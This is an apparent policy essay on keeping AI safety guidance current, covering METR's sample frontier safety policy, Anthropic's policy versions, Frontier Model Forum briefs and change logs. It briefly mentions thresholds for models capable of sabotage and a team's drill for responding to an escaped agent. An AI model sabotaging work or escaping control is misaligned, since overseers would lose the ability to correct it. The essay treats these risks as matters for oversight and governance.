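METR's alternative test has aged better than the 40-hour threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for that share. The estimate measures a company's progress, whereas the August test measures researchers' work.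 The November definition brings the two closer, because it refers to the gain in AI development that would come from doubling every researcher's speed. That gain is probably less than twofold, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Anthropic may therefore have met the November definition while the best public models were still well short of 40 hours, though its unreleased models were stronger and may have passed that threshold too.

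### Version numbers, review dates and triggers

Writers have several ways to keep guidance current, and each leaves something for the user to do:

| Method | Example | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4 | Finding out whether the rules became stricter or looser |
| Change log | METR's note on its risk tiers | Checking whether the summary mentions the change that matters |
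| Review date | At least every 12 months in METR's sample policy | Noticing what changes between reviews |
| Trigger for revision | A serious incident or near miss involving the company's models or similar ones | Recognising that the event has happened |
| Withdrawal | A notice that nobody should use the document any more | Going back to the source and seeing the notice |

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so a yearly review alone is too slow for anything tied to model ability. METR's sample policy therefore also requires the company to reassess its policy after an incident, if it is about to change how it develops models in a way that could make them unacceptably risky, or if its safeguards lose much of their effect. The November version also counts a model as capable of sabotage if there is evidence that time horizons, the policy's own measure, no longer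 predict what models can do unsupervised. Few writers of guidance plan for their measure to stop working, and more could.

Anthropic revised its policy slowly at first and then quickly. METR dates version 1.0 to September 2023 and version 2.0 to October 2024, 13 months later. Version 3.0 followed in February 2026, and versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 had appeared by the end of May. The version numbers help outsiders cite the right text and see roughly how large a change Anthropic thinks it has made, but they don't show whether a change tightens or loosens the policy. Version 3.0, for example, removed the promise to pause unilaterally.

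The Frontier Model Forum relies more on titles to show that its guidance is provisional. Of the 18 issue briefs on its list, five have "preliminary" in the title, two have "emerging" and one has "early". These words are an honest warning when a brief first comes out, but they are less useful later because the list has no version numbers, review dates or notices of withdrawal. "Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations" dates from July 2024, and two preliminary taxonomies date from that December. The Forum published a longer report on assessing frontier capabilities in April 2025, but readers can't tell from the list whether it replaces any of them. The Forum could fix this by adding a status to each entry, such as "still current", "replaced by" or "no longer recommended".

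### The price of frequent revision

Every revision takes time from the people who use the guidance. If a company has 50 engineers who each spend an hour on a new version, quarterly updates will take 200 hours a year, not counting any time spent changing products. Staff may also stop reading updates if most of them only fix wording. And a team that has practised one response to an escaped agent may hesitate during a real escape if the steps have just changed.

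Specific instructions need revising most often. "Use a strong algorithm for passwords" will be good advice for decades, but "Do not use MD5" will have to be extended to other algorithms as they weaken. People who don't understand the subject depend on specific instructions, so the guidance that serves them best tends to go out of date soonest, and they are the least likely to notice.

One remedy is to separate the parts that change quickly from the rest. The main text could require a company to test its model against a current threshold before release, and a dated appendix could give the threshold and the test. The writers could then revise the appendix every few months without asking anyone to relearn the procedure.

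Users also need to know whether a change relaxes a rule. METR's sample policy, following SB 53, requires the company to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A change log could go further and mark each entry as stricter, looser or neither. In two lines, METR could have marked the raising of the AI research tier from 8 to 40 hours as looser and the increased protection of model weights as stricter. Readers might still disagree about whether the whole change was wise, but they would know that part of it relaxed a rule.

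### How a company learns that its copy is old

Updates to guidance often don't reach the people who use it. METR released its sample policy into the public domain, so a company can copy it without telling METR, and METR has no way to send that company a correction. The August version links back to the April one but not forward to the November one, which didn't exist yet. A manager who saved the August file would find a date, a version number and a promise of regular review, which would make it look well maintained even after the November version came out.

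The same manager might also have missed a change in METR's opinion of its own work. In August, METR wrote that the sample did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal policy. In November, it wrote that it did not believe the sample was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, which a company that had adopted the August text would have had good reason to know.

METR appears to keep the newest version at a fixed web address and move older ones to addresses with a date in them. A company that saved the file instead of the link could therefore miss updates. METR's template for pre-frontier companies has no date or version number, although METR tells companies that adopt it to keep a change log and link to their earlier versions.

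Software developers already have a good solution to a similar problem. Common tools warn them when a library their product depends on, written by other people, is out of date or has been withdrawn. An intermediary could publish each template's current version number in a format these tools can read. A company that kept its safety policy alongside its code would then get a warning about an outdated template in the same place as its warnings about libraries.

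Until somebody builds this, a company can write the source, version and date of copying at the top of its own document and name a person to check the source every month. The four engineers are working from a summary, which may not be updated when OWASP revises its list, so they should check the list itself. They should also reread the page whenever they give the assistant a new tool, because a version number doesn't reflect changes to their own product.
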